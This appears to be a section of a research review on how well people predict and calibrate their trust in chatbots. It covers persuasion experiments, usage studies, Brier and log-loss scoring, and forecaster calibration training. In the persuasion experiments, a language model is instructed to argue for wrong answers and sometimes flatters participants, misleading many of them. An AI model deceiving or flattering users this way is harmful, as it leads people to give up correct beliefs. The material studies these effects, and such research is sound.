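Taken together, the two displays reduced the error in people's final ratings, measured against the average over the conversation, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations compared with the control group (d = −0.36). The live display reduced error more than the fixed one (d = −0.32), especially for the role-play character. The control group became more confident in their ability to predict, but people who saw a display did not.

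The largest improvement was in the ratings people made before chatting (d = −0.49), when the chart was next to the rating form and they could read the answers off it. The effect was still only moderate, which suggests that many people did not use the chart much or did not believe it. To find out whether people learned anything from the chart, the researchers would have needed a third session in which the same people predicted a chatbot's behaviour without it.

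### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied reliance rather than prediction, but their four experiments are relevant because they controlled how often the AI was right and whether people found out. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and students got only about half right.

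Each participant then discussed five of their answers with an adviser in separate short conversations. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

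| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their last answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of their last answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students, sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
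| 4: 140 adults, mostly sure, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: 123 adults, mostly sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and those with the unreliable assistant became harder to persuade. But after four wrong answers in a row, the assistant still persuaded 61% of them. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, since these were the questions people felt least sure about.

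Experiment 2 no longer showed people the correct answers, and an assistant that had always been wrong now persuaded as many of them as one that had always been right. The researchers had expected people to notice contradictions or strained arguments over four conversations.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 addressed this by randomly choosing who would learn the correct answers. It also made persuasion harder, because the last conversation was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Again, a good record made the assistant more persuasive only when people knew about it. Without feedback, the wrong assistant was slightly more persuasive, at 48% against 38%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

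In that last conversation, however, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The 67% are people who let a previously reliable assistant talk them out of something they knew. Feedback had taught them how often the assistant was right but had not helped them recognise when it was wrong. Trusting a source after four correct answers is sensible. But the result shows that learning a system's general accuracy does not teach a person to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and it can make a rare mistake more dangerous.

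Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for a given answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but barely helped the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often could not explain even correct answers convincingly. One adviser claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". When arguing for a true answer, human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations and the AI in about 5%.

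Trust in AI starts high, but good results can still increase it. Jones and colleagues agree that it starts high, but conclude that it is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and a perfect record raised this only to 90%. But most of its first arguments were for true answers, which are easier to defend. When the researchers used a fairer starting point, the rise was from 74% to 90%.

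Participants had five conversations with the assistant, each lasting a little over a minute in Experiment 1. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the assistant was instructed to mislead them. A person who uses the same chatbot for months has far more chances to notice when it is misleading.

### Why errors go unnoticed

More chances to learn help only if the user can tell that an answer is wrong, and people tend to ask about things they don't know. A participant in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said, "I just trusted the AI when I didn't know the answer already". Users can't always rely on feeling sure, either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people find difficult, so everyday knowledge is probably more dependable.

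Events sometimes show that a chatbot was wrong, but Jones and colleagues point out that this feedback can be late, mixed up with other causes or missing. If a chatbot praises the plan for a café and the café closes two years later, the owner can blame the rent, the location or the coffee. If it gives bad advice about a quarrel between friends, they may never find out what the right advice would have been.

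Even when people doubt an answer, they may not draw a conclusion about the system. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so participants evidently noticed some difference. Yet by the last conversation, those who had heard four wrong arguments trusted the assistant no less than those who had heard four right ones. Jones and colleagues suspect that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

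People may also learn something about an assistant's accuracy that doesn't show in how much they rely on it. At the end of Experiment 2, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave 3.0 to the assistant that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong, although the two had been equally persuasive. If the researchers had asked how likely the assistant's next answer was to be correct, they might have found a small difference between these groups. That difference would have been a crude measure of accuracy, because participants also gave 4.0 to the assistant that was right half the time.

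Fluent and confident explanations make errors harder to see. In Experiment 3, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. Without feedback, these messages persuaded 16% of people after four wrong hints, compared with 48% for the assistant that could argue for its answer. When the models argued for false answers, they were more likely to acknowledge the user's view before contradicting it. Models that used flattery in their first message succeeded more often, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

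People who found out that the assistant was wrong still struggled to see why. In Experiment 1, participants with the always-wrong assistant rated it about as likely to have made errors (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Someone who puts the mistakes down to ignorance will expect the assistant to get some of the next questions right, while someone who knows about the instruction can predict its answer every time by working out the correct one and choosing the other.

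Ordinary users also seldom write down what they expect. Someone who vaguely expects the café chatbot to be honest can read "What a brave idea! You might look into footfall" and feel that this is roughly what they expected. If they had written "80% chance that it criticises the plan", they would have had to decide whether the reply counted as criticism. But people also need results to compare their written predictions with. Each person in the control group of Karny and colleagues recorded 24 ratings over the two sessions but never saw the scores.

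### People who have used AI for months

Long-term studies mostly record how people use AI and what they think of it, so they bear on prediction only indirectly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants came to see their chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they had. They may have been right, if they were learning which requests it handled well. But the control group in Karny and colleagues' study grew more confident without becoming more accurate, so coming to see a chatbot as more competent is poor evidence of skill at predicting it.

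Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, beginning with what was probably each person's first conversation. Individuals changed little over time. Their messages became 6 to 10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0 to 2%. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times larger. People who used Copilot on many days completed more of their tasks and asked for more complex things than people who used it rarely, but they already did so in their earliest conversations, so practice probably explains little of the difference.

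The measure of completed tasks is weak. An AI model labelled each conversation, and when two people checked a sample, they agreed with each other in only 62% of cases. The label also partly reflected whether the user had asked for anything definite, so it could have missed small gains in skill. Over time, people used Copilot for 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject, which helps explain why use teaches so little. A user who settles into a few familiar requests may come to know those well, but gets no new evidence about what else the system can do.

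The data in *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) look more encouraging. The company compared people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment. The gap was 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 after also adjusting for country, model and type of use.

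This may be learning, but Anthropic gives two other explanations. Early users may always have been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 70%. If everyone in the weaker half gives up within six months, those who remain will average 70%, which is 5 points above the new users' average of 65%, although nobody has learned anything. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this problem by comparing the same people at different times, so the small changes they found are better evidence about learning, at least for Copilot in 2024. Besides, a person can learn to write clearer requests and get better answers without getting better at predicting which answers will be wrong.

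Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show the clearest change with experience. The agent can carry out many steps by itself. Users with about ten sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, according to company figures republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But experienced users also let it act without approving its steps in a larger share of sessions than new users, who do so in about 20%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

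Experienced programmers may have learned to foresee where the agent will go wrong and to step in only there. But they might also interrupt more often because they no longer stop bad steps at the approval stage, or because they give the agent harder tasks. Programmers have an advantage over most other users because they can run the code to see whether it works.

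## How predictions are scored

Running the code shows a programmer whether it works, which is enough feedback for a yes-or-no guess. A 70% chance that the café chatbot will criticise the plan can't simply be marked right or wrong, so a scoring formula turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The choice of formula affects what people report and what they can learn from the result.

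### The Brier score and log loss

Meteorologists faced this problem first. They had argued for half a century about how to grade weather forecasts, partly because a forecaster could work out which forecast would earn the best grade and issue that instead of the one he believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove this temptation. For a yes-or-no event, the usual modern version is:

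Brier score = (q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Brier's original formula counts the error for both possible outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.

The main alternative is log loss, which uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

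log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast of a 70% chance of criticism has a log loss of 0.36 if the chatbot criticises the plan and 1.20 if it praises it. The table shows how four forecasts score on average if the chatbot criticises the plan in 70% of runs.

| Forecast of criticism | Brier score if it criticises | Brier score if it praises | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
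|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The forecaster who was certain of criticism picked the more likely outcome but still scored worse than someone who said 50%. Under the Brier score, certainty beats 50% only for people who are right more than three times in four. Log loss is much harsher, because a single wrong forecast made with complete certainty receives an infinite penalty.

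### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes three lines. Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster says q. The score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so:

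expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the first term "irreducible randomness". It depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The second term is the squared error in the stated probability, which is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes p therefore expects to do best by saying p. In the café case, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and saying 100% adds 0.3² = 0.09.

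Log loss is also strictly proper, but some natural-looking formulas are not. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who believed an outcome was 70% likely and said so would expect a score of 0.42, but could improve it to 0.30 by saying 100%, so this rule would train people to exaggerate their confidence.

### What a Brier score is made of

The formula above needs the true probability, which nobody knows for a real chatbot. With a record of many forecasts, a learner can split the average Brier score in another way that needs only the outcomes. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. For each group k, let P be the stated probability, f the share of cases in which the event happened, and w the group's share of all forecasts. Let F be the share of cases in which the event happened overall. Then:

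Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum of w(f − P)² over the groups
resolution = sum of w(f − F)² over the groups
uncertainty = F(1 − F)

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the decomposition by comparing three sets of forecasts. The first is the person's own. The second replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when the person gave that probability. The third gives the event's overall rate every time. Reliability is how much better the second set scores than the first, resolution is how much better the second scores than the third, and uncertainty is the third set's score.

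For example, Ana and Ben each estimated the chance that a chatbot would criticise each of ten plans, and it criticised seven. Ana said 70% for every plan, while Ben said 40% for the seven it criticised and 10% for the other three.

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.255 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.255 |

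Ben's score is worse than Ana's, and slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%, even though his resolution is as high as it can be. All of his loss comes from reliability, which measures calibration errors, so the totals alone would wrongly suggest that he knew less than Ana. Ben needs to replace his "40%" with a number near 100% and his "10%" with a number near zero. Ana can improve only by finding features of the plans that predict which ones the chatbot will criticise. Brier found a milder form of Ben's problem in 85 real forecasts of rain, where the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but needed adjusting.

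Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it doesn't measure whether predictions point in the right direction. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance of criticism whenever the chatbot goes on to criticise a plan, and 90% whenever it goes on to praise one. That person has full resolution but terrible reliability, because they have noticed a real difference between the plans and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

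Uncertainty measures how varied the outcomes were, and the learner has no control over it. It is highest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time. If Ana moves to a chatbot that criticises 90% of plans and says 90% every time, her score improves from 0.21 to 0.09 although her skill has not changed. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore say that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases. A skill score partly corrects for this by comparing a person's score with that of a simple reference forecast. With the overall rate as the reference, Ana's skill score is zero with both chatbots. Skill scores are not generally proper, though the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

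The decomposition can also mislead when there are few forecasts. Suppose Ana had varied her forecasts slightly, saying 66%, 67%, 68% and so on, and used each number only once. Each group would then contain one plan, so its observed rate would be either 0 or 100%. The formula would give her full resolution and poor reliability, which is the reverse of the truth. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping similar forecasts, such as everything from 60 to 70%, but each group still needs enough cases for its observed rate to be meaningful.

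### Scores as incentives and as lessons

Gneiting and Raftery distinguish between using a score to encourage honest, careful forecasts and using it to measure how good the forecasts are. A training programme needs both, and it also needs feedback that a beginner can understand, which a proper score doesn't guarantee.

As an incentive, the Brier score is weak near the truth. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 70% gives up only 0.01 on average. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to such incentives as the theory expects. They told students the chance that a red urn had been chosen over a blue one and then simply asked for that chance. The answer set the student's odds of winning $8, under a rule built on the squared error:

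| Report for red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. But the lower report looks safer, because it reduces the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. Students who saw these numbers often misreported a probability they had just been given, usually by moving towards 50%. *Belief Elicitation* (2020), the working paper behind the article, reports an error rate above 40% and finds that only 15% of participants consistently reported truthfully. Students who did not see the numbers made far fewer false reports, and those reports did not tend towards 50%.

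In one version of the experiment, students began without the numbers but saw after each round what odds their reports had earned. At first they were about as honest as the group that never saw the numbers, but by the end they misreported as often as the group that had them from the start. A learner who sees a score after every prediction could drift towards 50% in the same way, and a trainer might mistake this for growing modesty. The students were playing for money and had nothing to learn about the urns, so the drift may be smaller among people practising for their own benefit.

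Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that a proper score no longer guarantees honesty when only the top scorer wins a prize. A weak forecaster gains by exaggerating, since extreme predictions are occasionally right, while a strong forecaster who is well ahead gains by hedging to protect the lead. In one of their examples, a forecaster who knows that the true probabilities are 90% faces rivals who know nothing and say 50%. If there are at least 32 questions, the expert has a better chance of winning by saying 70% than by saying 90%. Adding more questions does not solve this, but the researchers also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is uncertain enough about how the other will do.

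Leaderboards are also poor evidence of who forecasts well. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors in probability ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the hundredth most accurate contestant. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants beat them by luck. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, as beginners do. The simulation also assumed that people's errors are unrelated, which Aldous concedes is unrealistic.

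For learners, the score also has to make sense at a glance. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes the design of an app in which people answer questions, state their confidence and immediately receive points. Users found it confusing to gain points for a wrong answer or lose them for a right one, and they expected a pure guess to earn nothing. Greenberg's solution is to rescale a proper score. For a question with two possible answers and a maximum of 10 points, the rescaled Brier score is:

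points = 10 − 40 × Brier score

A correct answer given with 70% confidence now earns 6.4 points, and a wrong one loses 9.6. At 100% confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 30. An answer given with 50% confidence always scores zero. In the café case, a forecaster who always says 100% loses 2 points per run on average, while one who always says 70% gains 1.6. The rule is still proper, but the penalty for overconfidence is easier to see.

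Greenberg warns against plain log loss for beginners because one confident mistake can lower a total score so much that the person can't recover, and suspects that a few such losses would make people afraid to be confident at all. These judgements come from building and testing the app, not from an experiment comparing how fast people learn under different scoring rules. Training studies with forecasters have addressed the separate question of whether scores improve people's calibration.

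### Why one reply teaches little

Even a well-designed score is mostly noise when it depends on a single random reply. Suppose the chatbot has a 70% chance of criticising the café plan, and one learner predicts 70% while another predicts 90%. The overconfident learner will get the better score whenever the chatbot criticises the plan, which is 70% of the time.

The solution is to run the chatbot on the same plan many times and compare the forecast with the observed rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which is about measuring the accuracy of language models, shows that averaging K answers to a question divides the variance due to chance by K. If a learner's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the observed rate, the earlier formula becomes:

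expected score = p(1 − p)/K + (q − p)²

With one run, this is the ordinary Brier score. As the number of runs, K, grows, the part of the score due to chance shrinks, while the part due to the learner's error stays the same.

| Runs of the same plan | Typical error in the observed rate | How often the 90% forecast beats the correct 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 70% |
| 10 | 14 points | 15%, with a tie in another 23% |
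| 100 | 5 points | 1% |

Probability predictions are easier to test for an AI system than for the weather, because a trainer can repeat the same input many times, while a forecaster sees each day only once. If someone predicts a 70% chance of a particular response to a café plan, the trainer can submit that plan a hundred times in an afternoon and count how often the response appears.

Repeating one question has limits, however. In Miller's example, where a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the model's estimated average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Similarly, a hundred runs of the café plan show a learner how the chatbot treats that plan, but not whether it is gentler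 with a user who mentions a sick parent. To learn that, the learner needs pairs of plans that differ in this detail, each run often enough to give a usable rate.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured. A model that answers "true" 70% of the time at the normal setting would answer "true" almost every time at zero. A learner who predicted 100% would then get a near-perfect score but be wrong about the system people actually use. When the answer is a single word, it is better to read the model's probability for that word directly. This does not work for a reply of several paragraphs that somebody has to read and classify.

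### Carlini's forecasting game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023), is a public game that tests failure prediction. Players state the chance, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4 answered a question correctly. The first question is about the capital of France, and later ones involve chess, crosswords and a restaurant bill. The game scores players by log loss, and at the end they learn whether they were overconfident.

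Carlini's results page lists other players' average loss on each of 28 questions. The mean of these figures is about 1.40. A player who left every forecast at the default of 50% would have had a loss of 0.69, and the players' average was worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions. The two exceptions were a question about the capital of France and an integration problem.

Players can be right about GPT-4 most of the time and still have a worse average log loss than if they had always said 50%. The game seems to treat complete certainty as 99.9%, so a prediction that is certain and wrong has a loss of 6.9. Players who were completely certain every time and right four times out of five would have an average loss of 1.38, almost exactly what the page shows. Their Brier score would be 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The averages are therefore strong evidence that players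 were overconfident, but they reveal little about how often players leaned the right way.

One player on Carlini's site had an average loss of 1.23 over 28 questions, and 60% of the total came from three wrong forecasts made with complete certainty. On the other 25 questions the average was 0.55, better than always saying 50%, so the most useful lesson for this player would be to stop using 0 and 1. The same 28 forecasts give a Brier score of about 0.29, which is also worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but by much less.

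The players chose to take part, so they may be more interested in AI, or more sure of their opinions about it, than most people. The questions may not be typical either. Carlini invites players to submit questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, and if the existing ones were chosen for the same reason, people would predict wrongly more often than they would with everyday requests.

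The averages also can't show whether anyone learned. If the list follows the order of play, the mean loss rose from 1.29 on the first 14 questions to 1.51 on the last 14. Players may have got worse, or they may have improved while the questions got harder. Telling these apart would require varying the question order between players and comparing early and late forecasts for the same question. Carlini also warns that the answers describe GPT-4 as it was at launch, and newer models have since replaced it. Someone who plays today can still find out that they are overconfident, but what they learn about GPT-4's abilities may be wrong for the model they use.

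## What calibration training did for forecasters

The players in Carlini's game were far too confident in their forecasts, and they learned this only at the end. Psychologists have studied overconfidence since the 1950s, mostly with quiz questions. They wanted to know whether regular feedback on earlier estimates would help people give better probabilities.

### Eleven sessions of quiz questions

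In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried intensive practice. One group went through 11 sessions in which they answered 200 general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. After every session, the researchers gave each person detailed feedback on their calibration, but not the correct answers. For example, someone might learn that only 75% of their "90% sure" answers were right.

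Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training, so they had little to gain there.

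Such a fast gain suggests that people learned something simple. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, interpret the gain as people adjusting the numbers they reported. Someone who learns that they are right only 75% of the time when they say "90%" can immediately start saying 75%, without thinking any harder about the questions. This would also explain why the training transferred poorly, since another task may require a different adjustment.

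The researchers retested 15 of the trained people three months to a year after their training. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compared these 15 with 12 untrained people and with eight experts, researchers and assistants familiar with the findings on overconfidence. Everyone answered the same 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
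|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal = 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people knew no more than the untrained ones, but they were better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and how often they were right was about 7 percentage points, compared with 11 for the untrained group. Over the 500 questions, trained people gave an average of about two wrong answers with complete confidence, while untrained people gave about 17. A player who made the same reduction in false certainty in Carlini's game would avoid the heaviest penalties without learning anything about GPT-4.

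The last row of the table shows that training did not make people's confidence more sensitive to how hard a question was. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into easy and hard ones by comparing the two numbers behind each question. If one city is ten times as large as the other, for example, the question is probably easy. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, so their confidence should have been about 23 points higher on the easy ones. The sensitivity figure is the actual rise in confidence divided by the rise in correct answers. It averaged 30% for the trained people, which was no better than the untrained group's 37%.

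The improvement in calibration may have depended on the difficulty of the retest. The trained group got about 67% of the questions right at the end of training and 68% on the retest, so the confidence they had learned happened to suit the new test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the group may simply have been lucky. They estimate that trained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, and untrained people on one where they got 78% right, so the untrained group could be better calibrated on an easy enough test. The comparison was also between different people, and a third of the trained group did not return for the retest.

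The eight experts, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, had learned about overconfidence by studying it in others. All of them were underconfident. The researchers think the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. They were better than the other groups at adjusting to difficulty, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain how they did it, which makes it hard to teach. Telling people more about the task does not seem to be enough either. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, an experiment with 71 people, longer instructions did not improve calibration.

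### Why weather forecasters do well

Weather forecasters get far more practice at estimating probabilities than anyone in a laboratory. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow soon learns whether it rained, and makes another forecast the next day. Murphy and Winkler concluded from American programmes, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that experienced weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were not.

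Good tools, as well as daily feedback, may explain why forecasters are well calibrated. The National Weather Service produces statistical probability forecasts for many kinds of weather, and forecasters consult them before making their own. If the statistical forecast is well calibrated, a forecaster who copies it will be too, even if she has learned nothing from her past mistakes. Selection could also play a part, since some people use probabilities well without any training, and weather services may tend to hire them, or they may be the ones who stay in the job.

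Other groups help to separate these explanations. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites good calibration among expert bridge players, who estimate their chances of making a contract, and among racetrack bettors. Both groups get clear and repeated feedback. A bridge player at the table has no statistical forecast to copy, so good tools are not essential for good calibration. Selection is still a possible explanation, because people who constantly misjudge their chances at bridge or the races may give up.

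The strongest evidence that feedback helps comes from field studies published in the mid-1980s, in which Murphy and colleagues found that weather forecasters benefited from information about their own calibration. Daily outcomes alone had therefore not taught the forecasters everything they could learn about their calibration.

Good calibration also doesn't show how much a forecaster knows about tomorrow's weather. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the local average chance of rain every morning, just as Ana gave every business plan a 70% chance of criticism.

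### Plain outcomes and summaries

A forecaster who learns each day whether it rained would need to keep a tally for months to find out that it rains only 60% of the time when she forecasts a 70% chance. Performance feedback gives her that tally by comparing her forecasts with the outcomes over many cases.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared feedback that gave only the outcomes with three kinds of performance feedback: calibration, resolution (how well forecasts separate cases with different outcomes), and covariance (how closely forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes). Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved participants' calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high.

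Outcome feedback can also help. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) had people forecast stock prices and gave them one of three kinds of feedback: simple outcomes, outcomes in the format of the forecasting task, or an overall score with calibration details. Calibration improved in all three groups, but skill, which the researchers measured separately, did not improve in the group that saw only simple outcomes. The second group's success suggests that the format matters, because its members could compare outcomes directly with their forecasts.

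A more recent review, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024), finds several studies in which performance feedback improved calibration and two in which it did not. The evidence for telling forecasters only the outcomes is more mixed. This improved calibration in some experiments but turned overconfidence into underconfidence in others. It can also encourage hindsight bias, in which people who know the result believe they had expected it all along. In one experiment, outcomes alone worked as well as outcomes and performance feedback together, so performance feedback is not always necessary.

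Forecasters who see each outcome before making their next forecast have an advantage over those who only get a summary at the end of a session. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who know all previous outcomes when they make each forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without those outcomes, they should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a user is 70% sure that a chatbot's hidden instructions tell it to criticise every business plan, and otherwise expects it to praise every plan. She should forecast a 70% chance of criticism for each of 100 plans. If she sees no replies until the end, she will find either 100 criticisms or none, and will look badly calibrated even though her reasoning was sound. If she sees the first reply before making her second forecast,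 she can correct all her remaining forecasts.

Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Their conclusion is too broad for people who are overconfident across many unrelated questions, because no single mistaken belief could explain their overconfidence. But it is a good reason not to judge a person's calibration from many cases that all depend on the same unknown fact.

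In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) gave some people feedback on their performance and others what they call environmental feedback, which is information about the subject being judged. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence. Environmental feedback improved discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, but made people more overconfident.

### The Good Judgment Project

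Starting in 2011, the Good Judgment Project tested training on forecasts of world events, rather than on quiz questions whose answers were already known. The project was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants estimated, for example, the chance that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could update their forecasts until the question closed.

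Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different kinds of training and to working alone or in teams. The most effective lesson took about 45 minutes and taught people to:

- start from a reference class, meaning how often similar events had happened before
- average estimates from several sources, such as polls, models and expert panels
- extend past trends when a question concerned a quantity that changes over time
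- watch for common errors, such as overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports one's view

Both trained and untrained forecasters could see their Brier scores, so the experiment tested only what a lesson adds to feedback. The table shows second-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. They are on Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.50.

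| Group | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%. The true effect may be larger, because some people in the untrained group had taken a different course the year before. Working in a team helped more than training did, and trained teams were clearly better than untrained ones only in the middle period. Team members may have learned much of what the lesson taught from each other.

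The project continued for two more years with revised versions of the course, each designed to take an hour or less. Across the four years, forecasters with probability training had Brier scores 6 to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters, so the benefit of a short lesson lasted through a tournament of eight to ten months. But participants could reread the material at any time and the course changed from year to year, so these results don't show how long the benefit of a single lesson would last.

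The training improved resolution as well as calibration, and just lowering one's probabilities would not have done both. The likely reason is that the training also taught forecasters how to research a question. They could look up how often leaders in Berlusconi's position had survived, for example, and so gain evidence about his case, while people taking a quiz could not look anything up.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on reference classes were more accurate than others, but those that drew on a newer part of the course about political reasoning were not. These are only correlations and can mislead. For example, forecasters who ticked the box for reviewing past mistakes had worse scores, probably because people review their mistakes after a bad forecast.

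A good forecasting method sometimes gives worse results on a particular question. One question in the first year asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would cause at least one civilian death by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with how often such clashes had occurred, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death, which counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

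### Practice, teams and selection

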